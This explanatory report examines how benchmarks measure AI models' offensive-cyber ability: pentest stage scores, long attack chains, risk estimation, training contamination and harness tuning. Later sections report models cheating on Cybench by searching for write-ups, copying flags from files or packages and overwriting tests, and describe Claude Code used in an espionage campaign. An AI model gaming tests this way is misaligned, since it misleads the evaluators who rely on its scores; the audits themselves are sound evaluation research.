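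Public benchmarks rarely test whether a model can evade detection. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best on challenges involving evasion and other ways of staying hidden, solving 40% of them. It solved only 6.25% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities, the skill that most public tests measure, so a reader with only an exploitation score would have missed its best result. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that one reason for the difference is that evasion tasks usually need shorter sequences of commands, which leave fewer chances for a mistake. The higher score may therefore reflect shorter tasks as much as skill at evasion.

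### From single stages to a whole attack

A model that can perform each part of an attack may still fail to combine the parts. The most detailed evidence comes from *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built 12 vulnerable websites based on real incidents, each with a known chain of attack. Professional testers worked through the sites by hand, and their answers became the standard for 346 smaller tasks covering five stages of an attack. The researchers then ran nine models on each stage.

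| Stage | What the score measures | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering possible weaknesses | Items on both the model's and the experts' lists, divided by items on either | 0.29 |
| Discarding those that don't apply | The same overlap | 0.55 |
| Choosing what to attack next | Agreement with the experts' ranking, multiplied by the overlap in top choices | 0.25 |
| Writing the exploit | Share of exploits that have the intended effect | 0.26 |
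| Repairing a faulty exploit | Share that run without errors after at most five revisions | 0.60 |

Yang and colleagues compared several automated tools on the whole attack, running each tool three times on each website with GPT-4o. The autonomous agent PentestAgent succeeded in one of its 36 runs (3%), and VulnBot, another autonomous agent, succeeded in two of its 36 (6%).

He and colleagues summarise these results as an average stage score of 0.41 and an end-to-end success rate below 6% for fully autonomous agents. The revised version of the original paper supports the general point but not the exact figures. Its five stage scores average 0.39. More importantly, two other automated systems did much better than PentestAgent and VulnBot. An automated version of PentestGPT and a simple program that took GPT-4o through the stages in a fixed order each succeeded in 31% of runs. PentestGPT reached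 39% when human experts carried out its suggestions. Without human help, the same model thus succeeded in 3% to 31% of runs, depending on the software around it.

Subtracting one number from the other could also mislead. An overlap between two lists isn't a probability of success, and the stage average covers nine models, while the whole-attack tests used only one. The repair score also counts exploits that run without errors, even if they wouldn't break into anything. In the stage tests, the model was given the experts' answers from the previous stage, so its earlier mistakes couldn't carry over.

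Yang and colleagues avoided these problems in a second experiment, which kept the fixed program, the model and the websites but replaced the model's output at a chosen stage with the experts' answers. Success rose from 31% to 50% when the experts supplied the list of weaknesses, to 53% with their filtered list and to 67% with their choice of what to attack. GPT-4o could evidently carry out many attacks that it couldn't plan. In one scenario it went straight for control of the server, although it first had to gain access to the site. A ranking of the vulnerabilities by published severity score agreed with the experts about as well as the average model did (0.245 against 0.25).

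Gelei Deng co-wrote *PentestEval* and the survey that cites it, and also led the work on PentestGPT, the tool that did best. *PentestEval* gives enough detail for others to repeat the comparison. Until they do, the ranking of the tools is less certain than the finding about planning.

### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a single failure ends it, and a model has a 95% chance of completing each step it reaches. The model then has about a 19% chance (0.95^32) of completing the attack. To have an even chance, it would need to complete each step about 97.9% of the time. Small differences in reliability can therefore greatly affect the chance that a long attack succeeds, even though they barely change scores on a benchmark of short puzzles.

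The calculation assumes that the model gets one try at each step. If it gets two, and the second is as likely to succeed as the first, it fails a step only when both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. The chance of completing the attack then rises from 19% to 92%. But a second try is usually less likely to succeed, because a model that failed for lack of knowledge will usually fail again. If half of its failures are permanent in this way, each step has a 2.5% chance of stopping the attack however many times the model tries, and the chance of completing the attack can't exceed about 44%.

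Detection also matters when an attacker has to retry. Suppose again that the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, but that defenders notice half of all failed tries and shut the attacker out. The overall chance of success then falls from 92% to 43%. A test without defenders misses this effect, so it overstates the model's chance of success, especially in longer attacks.

Steps can also depend on one another. In the extreme case, a model understands the network in 95% of its runs and completes every step, and in the other 5% misunderstands it and completes none. Its success rate is then 95% both on each step and on the whole attack. Dependence can also hurt the attacker, since a model that crashes a server at the fourth step may have nothing left to attack at the fifth, however well it does that step in isolation. Evaluators therefore can't predict the result of a long attack from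 success rates on separate steps, and have to run the whole attack.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests AI models on a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from the first reconnaissance to control of the entire network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. GPT-5.5 later completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 2 completions is too small to establish which model is better.

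These completions are the best evidence against the claim that skill at single steps doesn't add up to an attack. In the simple calculation above, finishing three times in ten would take a success rate of about 96% per step. The Last Ones also has more than one target, so the objection that tests have only one doesn't apply to it. But it has no active defenders, and models aren't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm, so the institute declined to conclude that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network.

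### What a capability score leaves out of a risk estimate

Even a perfectly realistic test would measure only what a model can do. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), by Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco, argues that this is a small part of what a risk estimate needs. Risk assessors in other fields ordinarily identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and how much harm it will do when it does. Benchmark developers identify a hazard when they choose a skill to test. Their results help somewhat in estimating frequency, since attackers are more likely to use a model that works, but don't help in estimating harm.

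How often attackers will use a model also depends on their circumstances. Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider whether the model makes an operation cheaper, whether it lets the attacker pursue many victims at once, how much expertise it takes to use, and whether it makes existing defences easier or harder to get past. The harm depends on who adopts the model and what they want, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it lets people carry out attacks who couldn't before.

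The main example is phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages to obtain passwords or money. Several studies had shown that language models write such messages well. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. If losing free addresses reduced phishing that much, the difficulty of writing messages was probably not what had limited it.

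Lukošiūtė and Swanda add that the studies may have tested the wrong skill. The security researcher Cormac Herley has argued that some swindlers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test of how convincingly a model writes would measure a skill these swindlers don't want.

The argument is right about the definition of risk, and it is a good reason not to call a benchmark score a "risk level". The phishing figures support it less well. They count reported attacks, so they would miss a change in how often attacks succeed or how much victims lose, and they end too early to rule out slow adoption, as the two researchers acknowledge. In practice, a developer also has to decide whether to release a model before any attacker has used it, when there is no evidence about adoption. A capability test is one of the few things that can inform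 that decision, and a convincing failure on a realistic test would settle much of the question, since criminals gain little from a tool that doesn't work.

Rodriguez and colleagues try to connect capability to the attacker's circumstances. They start from the attack chain, a standard model with seven stages: reconnaissance, preparing the weapon, delivering it, exploiting a weakness, installing malicious software, controlling it from outside and finally doing what the attacker came to do. They then ask where AI would make an attack cheaper, in four steps:

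1. Collect representative attacks. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, as well as on public incident reports. They chose types of attack that are common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI, such as phishing, malware and attacks with zero-days.
2. Find the bottlenecks, the stages that cost a human attacker most. They count time, labour, the expertise required and the difficulty of repeating the stage against many victims.
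3. Write tests for the bottlenecks. With outside partners, the researchers produced 50 new challenges and kept them separate from public competitions.
4. Estimate how far a model lowers the cost of each stage, and combine the estimates across the whole collection of attacks.

Under this approach, a result's importance depends on how much it lowers the attacker's costs. A model that excels at a stage that was already cheap, such as writing a phishing message, saves the attacker little money, while a modest ability to discover zero-days could save a lot because that work can take specialists months.

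Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50 challenges, and the researchers judged it incapable of carrying out a whole attack or of giving significant help with a serious one. That verdict applies to a model from early 2025. The method is still relevant, but the researchers carried out only part of their plan. They proposed measuring how long a task takes with and without AI and how much skill a user would need, but they mainly published solve rates, from which they infer where the costs of an attack might fall. The challenges are CTF puzzles. Using the attack chain to choose them improved the selection, but it did not make the scoring more realistic, because a run counts as a success if the flag appears anywhere in the model's commands or their output.

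Evidence about whether attackers adopt AI has begun to come from actual attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. The account comes from the company whose product the attackers used, and outsiders can't check the percentages. Still, the targets were real organisations with whatever defences they had, and a capable group evidently thought the model worth using.

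### Which way the error runs

Most of the six differences between benchmark tasks and real attacks make models look more dangerous than they are, which is what critics usually mean when they call benchmarks unrealistic. But each difference can also hide something a model can do.

| Difference | How it can raise the score | How it can hide capability |
|---|---|---|
| A known bug exists | The model never searches a sound system in vain | A grader that looks for the planted bug may give no credit for another one |
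| The prompt describes the bug | The model skips the discovery | Little, but a test that withholds a public description understates what an attacker who has read it could do |
| There is one target | The model needn't search a network or move through it | The model can't choose the weakest of many victims |
| Nobody defends | Nothing interrupts the attack | Little, but a test with the best available defences understates the danger to organisations that lack them |
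| Noise costs nothing | The model can try everything | Little, unless the harness limits the number of attempts more tightly than a real victim would |
| Success is a string | The model needn't steal or damage anything | A model that does everything but retrieve the string scores zero |

CyberGym's grader is an example of the first row. It rejects any input that also crashes the repaired program. A model that found a different, unrepaired flaw would therefore fail the task, because its input would crash both versions, even though an attacker would value that flaw more than the repaired one.

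Test designers sometimes deliberately rule out the easy routes into a system. Rodriguez and colleagues confined each of their exploitation challenges to a single service or machine, partly so that the model couldn't get in by other means, such as stolen passwords. This measures one skill more cleanly. But a real intruder would use a stolen password, so a low score doesn't mean that the system is safe from the model.

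Most benchmarks also make the model work alone, whereas the espionage group had people make the decisions that the model handled badly. According to He and colleagues, an agent completed 21% of the tasks in the AutoPenBench benchmark alone and 64% with human assistance. The 64% figure is the relevant one for a regulator worried about skilled criminals.

The meaning of a result depends on whether the test is easier or harder than a real attack. Some tests give the model the bug and the target, and take no account of the noise it makes. A model that does badly on such a test would probably do worse on a real network, as long as the evaluators gave it adequate tools and time, but doing well doesn't show that it could manage without the help. Success on a test with many machines and live defences is strong evidence of danger, though a model that fails may still be able to attack easier targets.

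A low success rate can be less reassuring than it looks, because attackers can usually find easier victims. VulnBot's 6% success rate on *PentestEval* is poor for a tool used to test one particular company's security. But a criminal with no particular target could use the same tool on 100 websites similar to those in the benchmark and expect to break into about six.

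## Checking whether the model was trained on the test items

A model that has already met a challenge and its solution can pass without the skill that the test is meant to measure. Competition organisers publish their challenges, contestants write up how they solved them, and software projects publish the repairs to their bugs. AI developers collect much of their training text from the same public internet. It is therefore reasonable to suspect memory behind a high score on almost any public benchmark, but people who say that a model "trained on the test" may mean any of four things:

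- Accidental inclusion. The developer collects a large part of the web, and the test items or their solutions are in it.
- Deliberate training. The developer knowingly trains the model on the test items to raise its score.
- Training on relatives. The developer trains the model on tasks of the same kind as the test items, but not on the items themselves.
- Harness tuning. The developer leaves the model alone and adjusts the prompt, the tools or other parts of the harness until the score on that test goes up.

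Accidental inclusion and deliberate training are both training contamination, because in both cases the model is trained on the test items. The evidence for the two is very different. Accidental inclusion is likely for any public test whose solutions were online before the developer collected its data, and researchers have found models recalling particular answers.

People often suspect developers of deliberately training models on test items, as Cisco's Amin Karbasi does, but this is seldom shown. Nobody appears to have published proof for an offensive cyber benchmark. Proof would normally require the developer's training data or testimony from somebody who worked on it. When a model reproduces a flag, outsiders can't tell whether the developer added the flag on purpose or collected it along with other training data.

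### Comparing the dates

The easiest check is to compare the date when an item's solution became public with the model's training cut-off, the date at which its training data ends. The benchmark's release date can be misleading because its items may be older. NYU CTF Bench, for example, came out in 2024, but its challenges come from contests held between 2017 and 2023.

EVMbench shows what this check can establish. OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released it on 18 February 2026 to test whether models can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, blockchain programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. At launch, it included 120 flaws from 40 security audits. Most came from public competitions in which independent auditors race to find flaws in a project's code.

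In a review of EVMBench published on 2 March, the smart-contract security company OpenZeppelin (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had probably been trained on the benchmark's audit reports. Most of the audits dated from 2024 and 2025, and the training cut-off was May 2025 for the two Claude models and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, estimate that roughly 36 of the 40 audits predate August 2025.

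EVMbench's two protections don't solve this problem. It blocks web access, so a model can't look up the answers, but it can still recall any it saw in training. It also contains a canary string, a distinctive marker that lets developers find the benchmark's files and exclude them from future training data. OpenZeppelin points out that the marker came too late for audit reports that were already online.

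Dates can show only that a model could have seen the test items. OpenZeppelin didn't test whether any model had retained a report's contents, and a model may retain little of a document that appeared once among billions in its training data. Dates are more reliable for ruling out exposure, provided the evaluator chooses a safe date. Peng and colleagues use the model's release date instead of its stated cut-off, because a developer must collect the training data before releasing the model.

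### Faulty answers among the newer items

OpenZeppelin then examined the EVMbench audits dated after August 2025, which models were least likely to have memorised. It found that at least four vulnerabilities labelled valid and high-severity in the benchmark could not be exploited in practice. One supposed attack depends on a subtraction going below zero and wrapping round to an enormous number, but the contract's programming language cancels any transaction in which this happens.

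In a test of 120 flaws, a model that repeats four errors in the answer key scores 3.3 percentage points higher than an otherwise equal model that correctly judges the code safe. This is enough to reorder models whose scores are close.

All four flaws concern Tempo, a blockchain for payments. OpenZeppelin attributes them to the uneven quality of public data about security issues, but these items apparently came from elsewhere. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes the Tempo scenarios as drawn from that blockchain's own security auditing, and Paradigm's announcement, *EVMbench* (Yukseloglu, 2026), mentions custom tasks from unreleased contracts. New items are less likely to have been memorised, but fewer people have had the chance to find mistakes in them.

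OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest because it sells audits and is building its own AI security tools. Its four objections are specific enough for any specialist to check against the code. Neither OpenAI nor Paradigm appears to have answered them publicly.

By July 2026 OpenAI had changed the number of vulnerabilities in its announcement from 120 to 117, and the best exploitation score from 72.2% to 71.0%. It gave no reason, so it is unclear whether it had removed any of the disputed items. The announcement's list of the benchmark's limitations doesn't mention training exposure, but OpenAI does cite as a precaution that the vulnerabilities are "historical and publicly documented". Using public vulnerabilities makes the benchmark safer to release, but also means that models may have seen the answers.

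### Comparing old items with new ones

If memory is helping a model, it should do worse on items that appeared after its training. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested this by entering models in five live online CTF contests in July and August 2025, before the organisers released the challenges to the public. Their software ran all the models under one team account and submitted only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the models barely disturbed the human competition.

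They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with two harnesses, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Each combination was allowed up to three attempts per challenge, with a budget of about $3 per attempt. The average success rate was 14.4% on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench and 6.3% in the live contests. All six combinations did at least twice as well on the old challenges as on the new ones.

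The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard, and Lee and colleagues could match them only roughly. They used the weights that CTFtime, a website that tracks these contests, gives each event based on participation, results and community votes. The average weight was 31.64 for the contests behind NYU CTF Bench and 39.64 for the live ones, which suggests that the live contests were somewhat harder. Each weight also describes a whole contest, so it can't show whether individual challenges are similarly hard.

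SekaiCTF, a hard contest with a weight of 55 and 37 challenges, accounts for part of the gap. Only one of the six combinations placed in it. The published percentages imply about 176 live challenges in total. Without SekaiCTF's 37, the live success rate would rise from 6.3% to nearly 8%, still well below 14.4%.

Harness tuning could explain some of the rest. Researchers had already evaluated both EnIGMA and D-CIPHER on fixed CTF benchmarks, and may have made design choices that suit those benchmarks. Lee and colleagues don't separate the effect of tuning from that of training exposure. They call their evidence suggestive and acknowledge that they can't say how much of the gap comes from contamination and how much from difficulty. The three models ranked the same on both sets, so exposure may inflate scores without changing which model comes out ahead.

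With a web search tool, D-CIPHER's average on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. In 71 logged cases, a model took a flag or a written solution from the internet. The models found these during the test, so the cases don't show what they had learned in training, although the same pages were available to anyone collecting training data. The survey by He and colleagues nevertheless lists them as "71 memorization events". A reader who relied on the survey would think that retraining the models on cleaner data could solve the problem, when the solution is to restrict their internet access.

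### When models do better on the new items

Peng and colleagues made a similar comparison for EVMbench. They collected 22 real attacks on smart contracts from after mid-February 2026, when all the models in their study were already available. They compared how often the models found the flaws in these contracts with the models' results on the original benchmark.

| Model | Flaws found, original EVMbench | Flaws found, new attacks |
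|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (high reasoning effort) | 22.5% | 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5 | 20.8% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools | 37.5% | 30.0% |

Seven of the eight set-ups tested did better on the new items, the opposite of what we would expect from contamination. This doesn't rule out that memory helped the models on the old items. Each new item is an attack involving exactly one flaw, whereas EVMbench averages three per audit, and OpenAI reports that models sometimes stop looking after they find the first. A model that found exactly one flaw in every code base would score 33% on EVMbench and 100% on the new attacks.

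For exploitation, by contrast, the best model scored 61.1% on the old tasks, but none of the five models tested on the new attacks exploited any of them (0 out of 110). In March, The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026) quoted Yajin Zhou, a co-author and co-founder of the security company BlockSec, who contrasted EVMbench's 72% with this 0%.

The two figures come from different tests. On the new attacks, the models had to read the state of a copied blockchain, obtain the necessary tokens and make a profit within six hours, with no hints, while the old tasks gave partial credit. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions were stricter. The score of zero shows that models of February 2026 could not carry out these attacks under those conditions, but not how much of the 72% came from memory. BlockSec also benefits from the conclusion that companies still need human auditors.

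An older model whose training ended before either set of items appeared could serve as a control, helping to separate the effect of an item's age from that of its difficulty. Suppose the older model solves 20% of the old items and 15% of the new ones, while a recent model solves 60% and 40%. The older model's solve rate falls by a quarter, which suggests that the new items are harder. If difficulty lowers both models' rates in the same proportion, it would take the recent model from 60% to 45%. Training on the old items might account for the remaining five points.

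No suitable older model exists for NYU CTF Bench, because its first contests date from 2017. Contest organisers record how many human teams solve each challenge, so evaluators could instead pair old and new challenges that similar shares of teams solved.

### Altered items and memorised flags

Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on an item and an altered copy. They change the names, numbers, file locations and flag but keep the underlying weakness. If the model scores lower on the copy, it was probably relying on memorised details.

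However, an altered item may not be as hard as the original. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues made similar changes in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) to produce varied training material, and models solved more challenges with the changes. Over four attempts, DeepSeek-V3 solved 217 challenges with them and 156 without. One reason is that the program that set up the challenges sometimes made mistakes, and each new configuration gave the model another chance at a working one. A comparison between original and altered items can therefore measure set-up faults as well as memory.

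Changing only the flag stops a model from passing by reciting the old one, but a model that remembers the solution can still use it to get the new flag.

The most direct test is to give the model the name of a challenge without its files and ask for the flag. A correct answer is strong evidence that the challenge was in the training data, because a model is very unlikely to guess a long, unusual string by chance. Failure is only weak evidence that the challenge was absent, since the model may have memorized the solution but not the flag, or may produce the flag only when the prompt resembles the document in which it appeared.

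Transcripts have the same limitation. Milner and colleagues classed only nine of the 1,056 flags in their study as recalled from training. That count is a minimum, because a model that remembers the method and then carries out the attack leaves a transcript that looks like a genuine solve. Other tools look for statistical signs of memorisation in a model's output across a whole benchmark, but according to Milner and colleagues, they can't show whether a single solve was recalled.

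Lee and colleagues tried to stop the models from relying on memory by telling them not to use any "pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" and to rely on their own reasoning. The success rate of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with D-CIPHER fell from 13.6% (49 of 360) to 9.7% (35 of 360). Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the original success came from contamination.

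That reading is possible, but a model can't stop using what it knows just because a prompt tells it to. The instruction may also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge, which would lower the score on new challenges too. Running the same prompt in the live contests would have tested this, since the models had no solutions to remember there. Chance may also explain part of the 14-solve difference.

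### A documented case from coding

The best-documented case of training exposure outside cybersecurity is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI helped prepare from 500 real bugs in open-source software. A model receives a description of a bug and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. In an audit published on 23 February 2026, OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

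OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that repaired every bug correctly could still score only about 84%.

Faulty tests and training exposure make each other worse. When a test accepts only solutions that resemble the original repair, a model that remembers the repair has an advantage over one that works out a different but equally good one. A higher score near the top of the scale may therefore reflect better memory. The 138 problems weren't a random sample, so the share of faulty tests among the other 362 is probably lower.

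EVMbench's critics also found both likely exposure to the test items and faulty reference answers. Cyber benchmarks that check for an effect on the target are less prone to this problem because they don't compare the model's method with a stored solution.

### Practice on similar challenges

CTF-Dojo is the clearest example of training on challenges related to the test items, which Zhuo and colleagues did openly. They took 658 challenges from an archive of past competitions kept by pwn.college, a teaching project at Arizona State University. They had two existing models attempt the challenges and kept records of the successful attempts. For some challenges, they also gave the models a published solution as a hint, with the flag removed, and later deleted the hints from the records.

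They kept at most two records per challenge, which left 486 records from 274 challenges, and trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on them. On three CTF benchmarks, the largest model's average success rate rose from 22.0% to 31.9%, a gain of 9.9 points. Milner and colleagues report the gain as up to 11.6 points.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (high-school level) | 65.9% | 83.5% |
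| NYU CTF Bench (university level) | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| Cybench (professional level) | 5.0% | 17.5% |

Zhuo and colleagues removed three challenges from the training set because the test benchmarks also contained them. The remaining challenges don't reveal the answers to the test items, and people also learn to hack by working through old puzzles. The gains grew steadily with the number of training records, which is consistent with the model learning reusable techniques.

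However, all three tests consist of CTF challenges, so the results can't show whether the trained model also became better at attacking real software. On Cybench, the increase from 5.0% to 17.5% means the model solved about five more challenges out of 40. The researchers also used the same harness, with the same limit of 40 rounds, to collect the training records and run the final test, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the harness.

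Whether such training counts as learning or test preparation depends on what the score is supposed to show. If someone wants to know how well a model solves CTF challenges, practice on other CTF challenges is a legitimate way to improve. It becomes test preparation when a developer presents the score as evidence of a broader skill that the training didn't improve. Results on a different kind of test, such as CVE-Bench or a cyber range, would help to distinguish the two, because a model that improves there as well has probably learned more than how to solve CTF challenges.

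Training on challenges related to the test items also makes models harder to compare. After such training, the largest Qwen3 model came within about five points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which averaged 37.2% on the three benchmarks. The two may still differ greatly on other security work, because the Qwen3 model had just been trained for this format. He and colleagues observe that CTF platforms are now used both to test and to train models, so buyers should expect most future models to have had similar training.

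Milner and colleagues add that CTF-Dojo accepted a record as successful if it ended in the correct flag, without checking how the model got there. Some of the 486 records may therefore contain shortcuts, and training on them could teach a model to take more.

CTF-Dojo also indicates that deliberate training on the test items would need little data. If 486 records of similar puzzles can add ten points, a few dozen records of the actual test items could probably add more, and outsiders would find so few records very hard to detect.

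### Tuning the harness

Harness tuning can raise a score without any change to the model. Peng and colleagues ran the same models on EVMbench with different harnesses, and an open-source harness scored higher than the model developer's own in five of six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5.0 points. Most of these results come from a single run, so chance may account for the smaller differences. A developer who repeatedly adjusts one harness to suit a test might gain more than this experiment found by switching harnesses.

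Some of that gain can be luck. Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks and the model has a 50% chance of solving each. A developer tries ten versions of the prompt, none of which changes the model's chances, and reports the best result. On average, that result will be about 62%.

The remedy is to adjust the harness on one set of tasks and test on another. Lee and colleagues did this with their own software, excluding four NYU CTF Bench challenges they had used to develop it. A reader can ask whether a harness's developer did the same and how many versions they tried.

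### Rising scores on unpublished tests

Training on test items can't explain all of the rise in published scores, because scores have also risen on tests that models are unlikely to have seen. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better than its predecessor on OpenAI's internal set of recent browser vulnerabilities. Scores on private suites such as Irregular's have risen too. But Irregular sells such tests and benefits when customers distrust public ones, and outsiders can't check whether its items have stayed equally difficult.

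The measured effects of exposure are also small compared with the overall rise in Cybench scores. Even if contamination caused the whole gap that Lee and colleagues found, it added only about eight points. The best published score on Cybench rose by more than 75 points between 2024 and 2026, partly because of a more generous set-up. The comparison is rough, since Lee and colleagues tested older models on a different benchmark, and newer models may have memorized more. But memorization would have to raise scores far more on Cybench than anyone has measured elsewhere to explain most of that increase.

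A private test may not stay unseen. When an outside evaluator runs one through a developer's online service, the prompts and the model's answers pass through the developer's computers. Whether they end up in training data depends on the developer's agreement with the evaluator and how carefully the developer follows it. Anyone relying on a score from a private test should ask how many times the evaluator has used the same items and whether the developer kept the prompts and answers.

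## Checking whether the answers could be found during the test

A model that never saw a challenge in training can still pass without solving it by finding the answer during the test. This is solution contamination, which CAISI defines as a model's use of information beyond what the evaluator intended and beyond what would be available in the real situation the test imitates.

Using new test items does little to stop a model from looking up the answers. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, a CTF competition takes place in June, and an evaluator uses one of its challenges in September. The challenge can't have been in the training data, but by September contestants will probably have published their solutions, and a model with internet access can read them. Comparing training and publication dates won't reveal this problem, so the evaluator has to know what the model could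 access on the day of the test.

Some answers are online because contestants post write-ups, organisers publish solutions to their old challenges, and benchmark developers release their tasks, sometimes with the flags. In the web-search experiment by Lee and colleagues, models copied a flag from an outside source in 63 of the 71 logged cases and worked from a published write-up in the other eight. One model installed a software package that gives researchers access to the benchmark and read the flag from it, since the package contained the flag for every challenge.

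Other answers are in the test environment. CAISI discovered that models had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file they could open. Coding tests have a similar problem when the model's copy of a project contains a history of later changes, including the fix it is supposed to write. Cutting off internet access doesn't remove these answers.

Whether models get answers mostly from the web or from flaws in the test depends on the set-up. Milner and colleagues used a harness whose standard form has no web search tool, and models looked up eight flags, while faulty targets or leaked files exposed 151. In Dreadnode's experiment, where the harness supplied search tools, almost all the cheating involved the web.

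### Three audits of Cybench

CAISI published the first of these audits in late 2025. It searched transcripts it had collected for other purposes and found four cases in which a model solved a Cybench challenge with a flag or walkthrough from the internet. Three involved OpenAI's GPT-5 and one involved the older o3. It found none among the other models it checked, which included Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Hamin and Edelman put such cases at 0.3% of all Cybench transcripts and call that a lower bound. If those four cases make up the 0.3%, CAISI had roughly 1,300 transcripts.

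In April 2026 Stein, Brown and colleagues published *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* (the Meerkat study). According to *Every Model Cheats*, they examined 464 successful Cybench transcripts and found 16 (3.4%), from four models, in which the model had searched for public write-ups or overwritten tests.

Dreadnode's own audit, *Every Model Cheats*, followed in July and found signs of cheating in 78 of 210 passes (37.1%). That rate is over a hundred times CAISI's and eleven times the Meerkat study's, although all three are for the same benchmark.

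### Dreadnode's experiment

The researchers gave 22 models from seven developers the same 23 Cybench challenges under three different prompts, for a total of 1,518 attempts. Thirteen challenges were on cryptography, four on web security and three on reverse engineering, and three were miscellaneous. The researchers describe all 23 as medium difficulty, within reach of current models but not trivial, although they include Robust CBC, the challenge that took human teams longest.

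The harness gave the models a command line, Python, and tools for searching the web, opening pages and extracting their text. Each model tried each challenge once under each prompt, with a limit of 30 minutes and 1,000 steps per attempt. The researchers discarded one set of 23 attempts, in which Grok 4.20 mostly stopped without doing anything, and analysed the remaining 1,495.

A web search counted as cheating if its wording showed that the model was looking for the solution, for instance because it asked for a write-up or named the competition, even if the search returned nothing. Searching for a general technique, such as a type of attack on encryption, did not count. Looking for the flag in the model's own container or reading the test software's files also counted as cheating. Reading the flag on the target as part of an attack was legitimate.

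The first prompt, the baseline, gave the models no instruction about cheating. They passed 210 of 506 attempts, a pass rate of 41.5%, but only 132 of those passes showed no sign of cheating, which gives a solve rate of 26.1% of all attempts. Every model tried to cheat at least once except DeepSeek-R1-0528, which did not pass any attempts.

Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 challenges in the baseline, or 83%. Eleven of those passes involved cheating, leaving eight clean passes, or 35%. It also tried to cheat on all four challenges it failed. In one cheated pass, the model spent some time taking apart a compiled program, wrote that the challenge was complex and came from a known competition, and then searched for it by name. It downloaded the organisers' public collection of solutions and submitted the flag it found there.

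Cheating was most common on the hardest challenges. Robust CBC and the four other challenges without a clean baseline pass account for 40 of the 78 cheated passes. By contrast, 21 of 22 models passed a reverse-engineering challenge called RPGO, 20 of them cleanly. How much cheating an evaluator finds would therefore depend on how hard the chosen challenges are.

A model that cheated on a challenge might have been able to pass it without the shortcut. Its search may have turned up nothing useful and it may then have solved the challenge by itself, but the researchers would still have excluded that pass from the solve rate. Where the model did copy the answer, nobody knows whether it could have worked it out. Opus 4.8's 35% is the share of challenges it passed without a shortcut when it was free to take one, which may differ from the share it could pass if it had no shortcuts. The other two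 prompts give some evidence on that second share.

### What a prohibition in the prompt changes

The second prompt, called standard, told the models to solve the challenge legitimately. It forbade them to search online for the flag or the solution, or to read the flag from the test's files. The third, called severe, warned that the evaluation was monitored, listed the forbidden actions and said that any of them would mean automatic failure, even with the correct flag.

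| | No instruction | Standard prohibition | Severe prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that involved cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Cheated passes | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Average solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

The averages under the standard prompt leave out Grok 4.20, so the comparison is fairer if the other columns leave it out too. The remaining 21 models passed 205 challenges with no instruction, 204 with the standard prohibition and 181 with the severe one. Of these passes, 130, 174 and 173 respectively were clean.

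The standard prohibition thus greatly reduced cheating but left the number of passes almost unchanged. This suggests that in the baseline the models looked up many answers they could have worked out. The researchers suggest that a model that can't look up the answer keeps working and sometimes succeeds. But part of the rise in the solve rate may only reflect a change in how runs are labeled. If a model searched in the baseline, found nothing useful and passed anyway, the same performance without the search now counts as clean.

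Results for the four models that passed the most challenges in the baseline show how far this can change a ranking.

| Model | No instruction: passed (clean) | Standard: passed (clean) | Severe: passed (clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 (15) | 17 (12) | 18 (17) |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 (15) | 17 (17) | 16 (16) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 (11) | 19 (14) | 18 (17) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8) | 20 (20) | 14 (14) |

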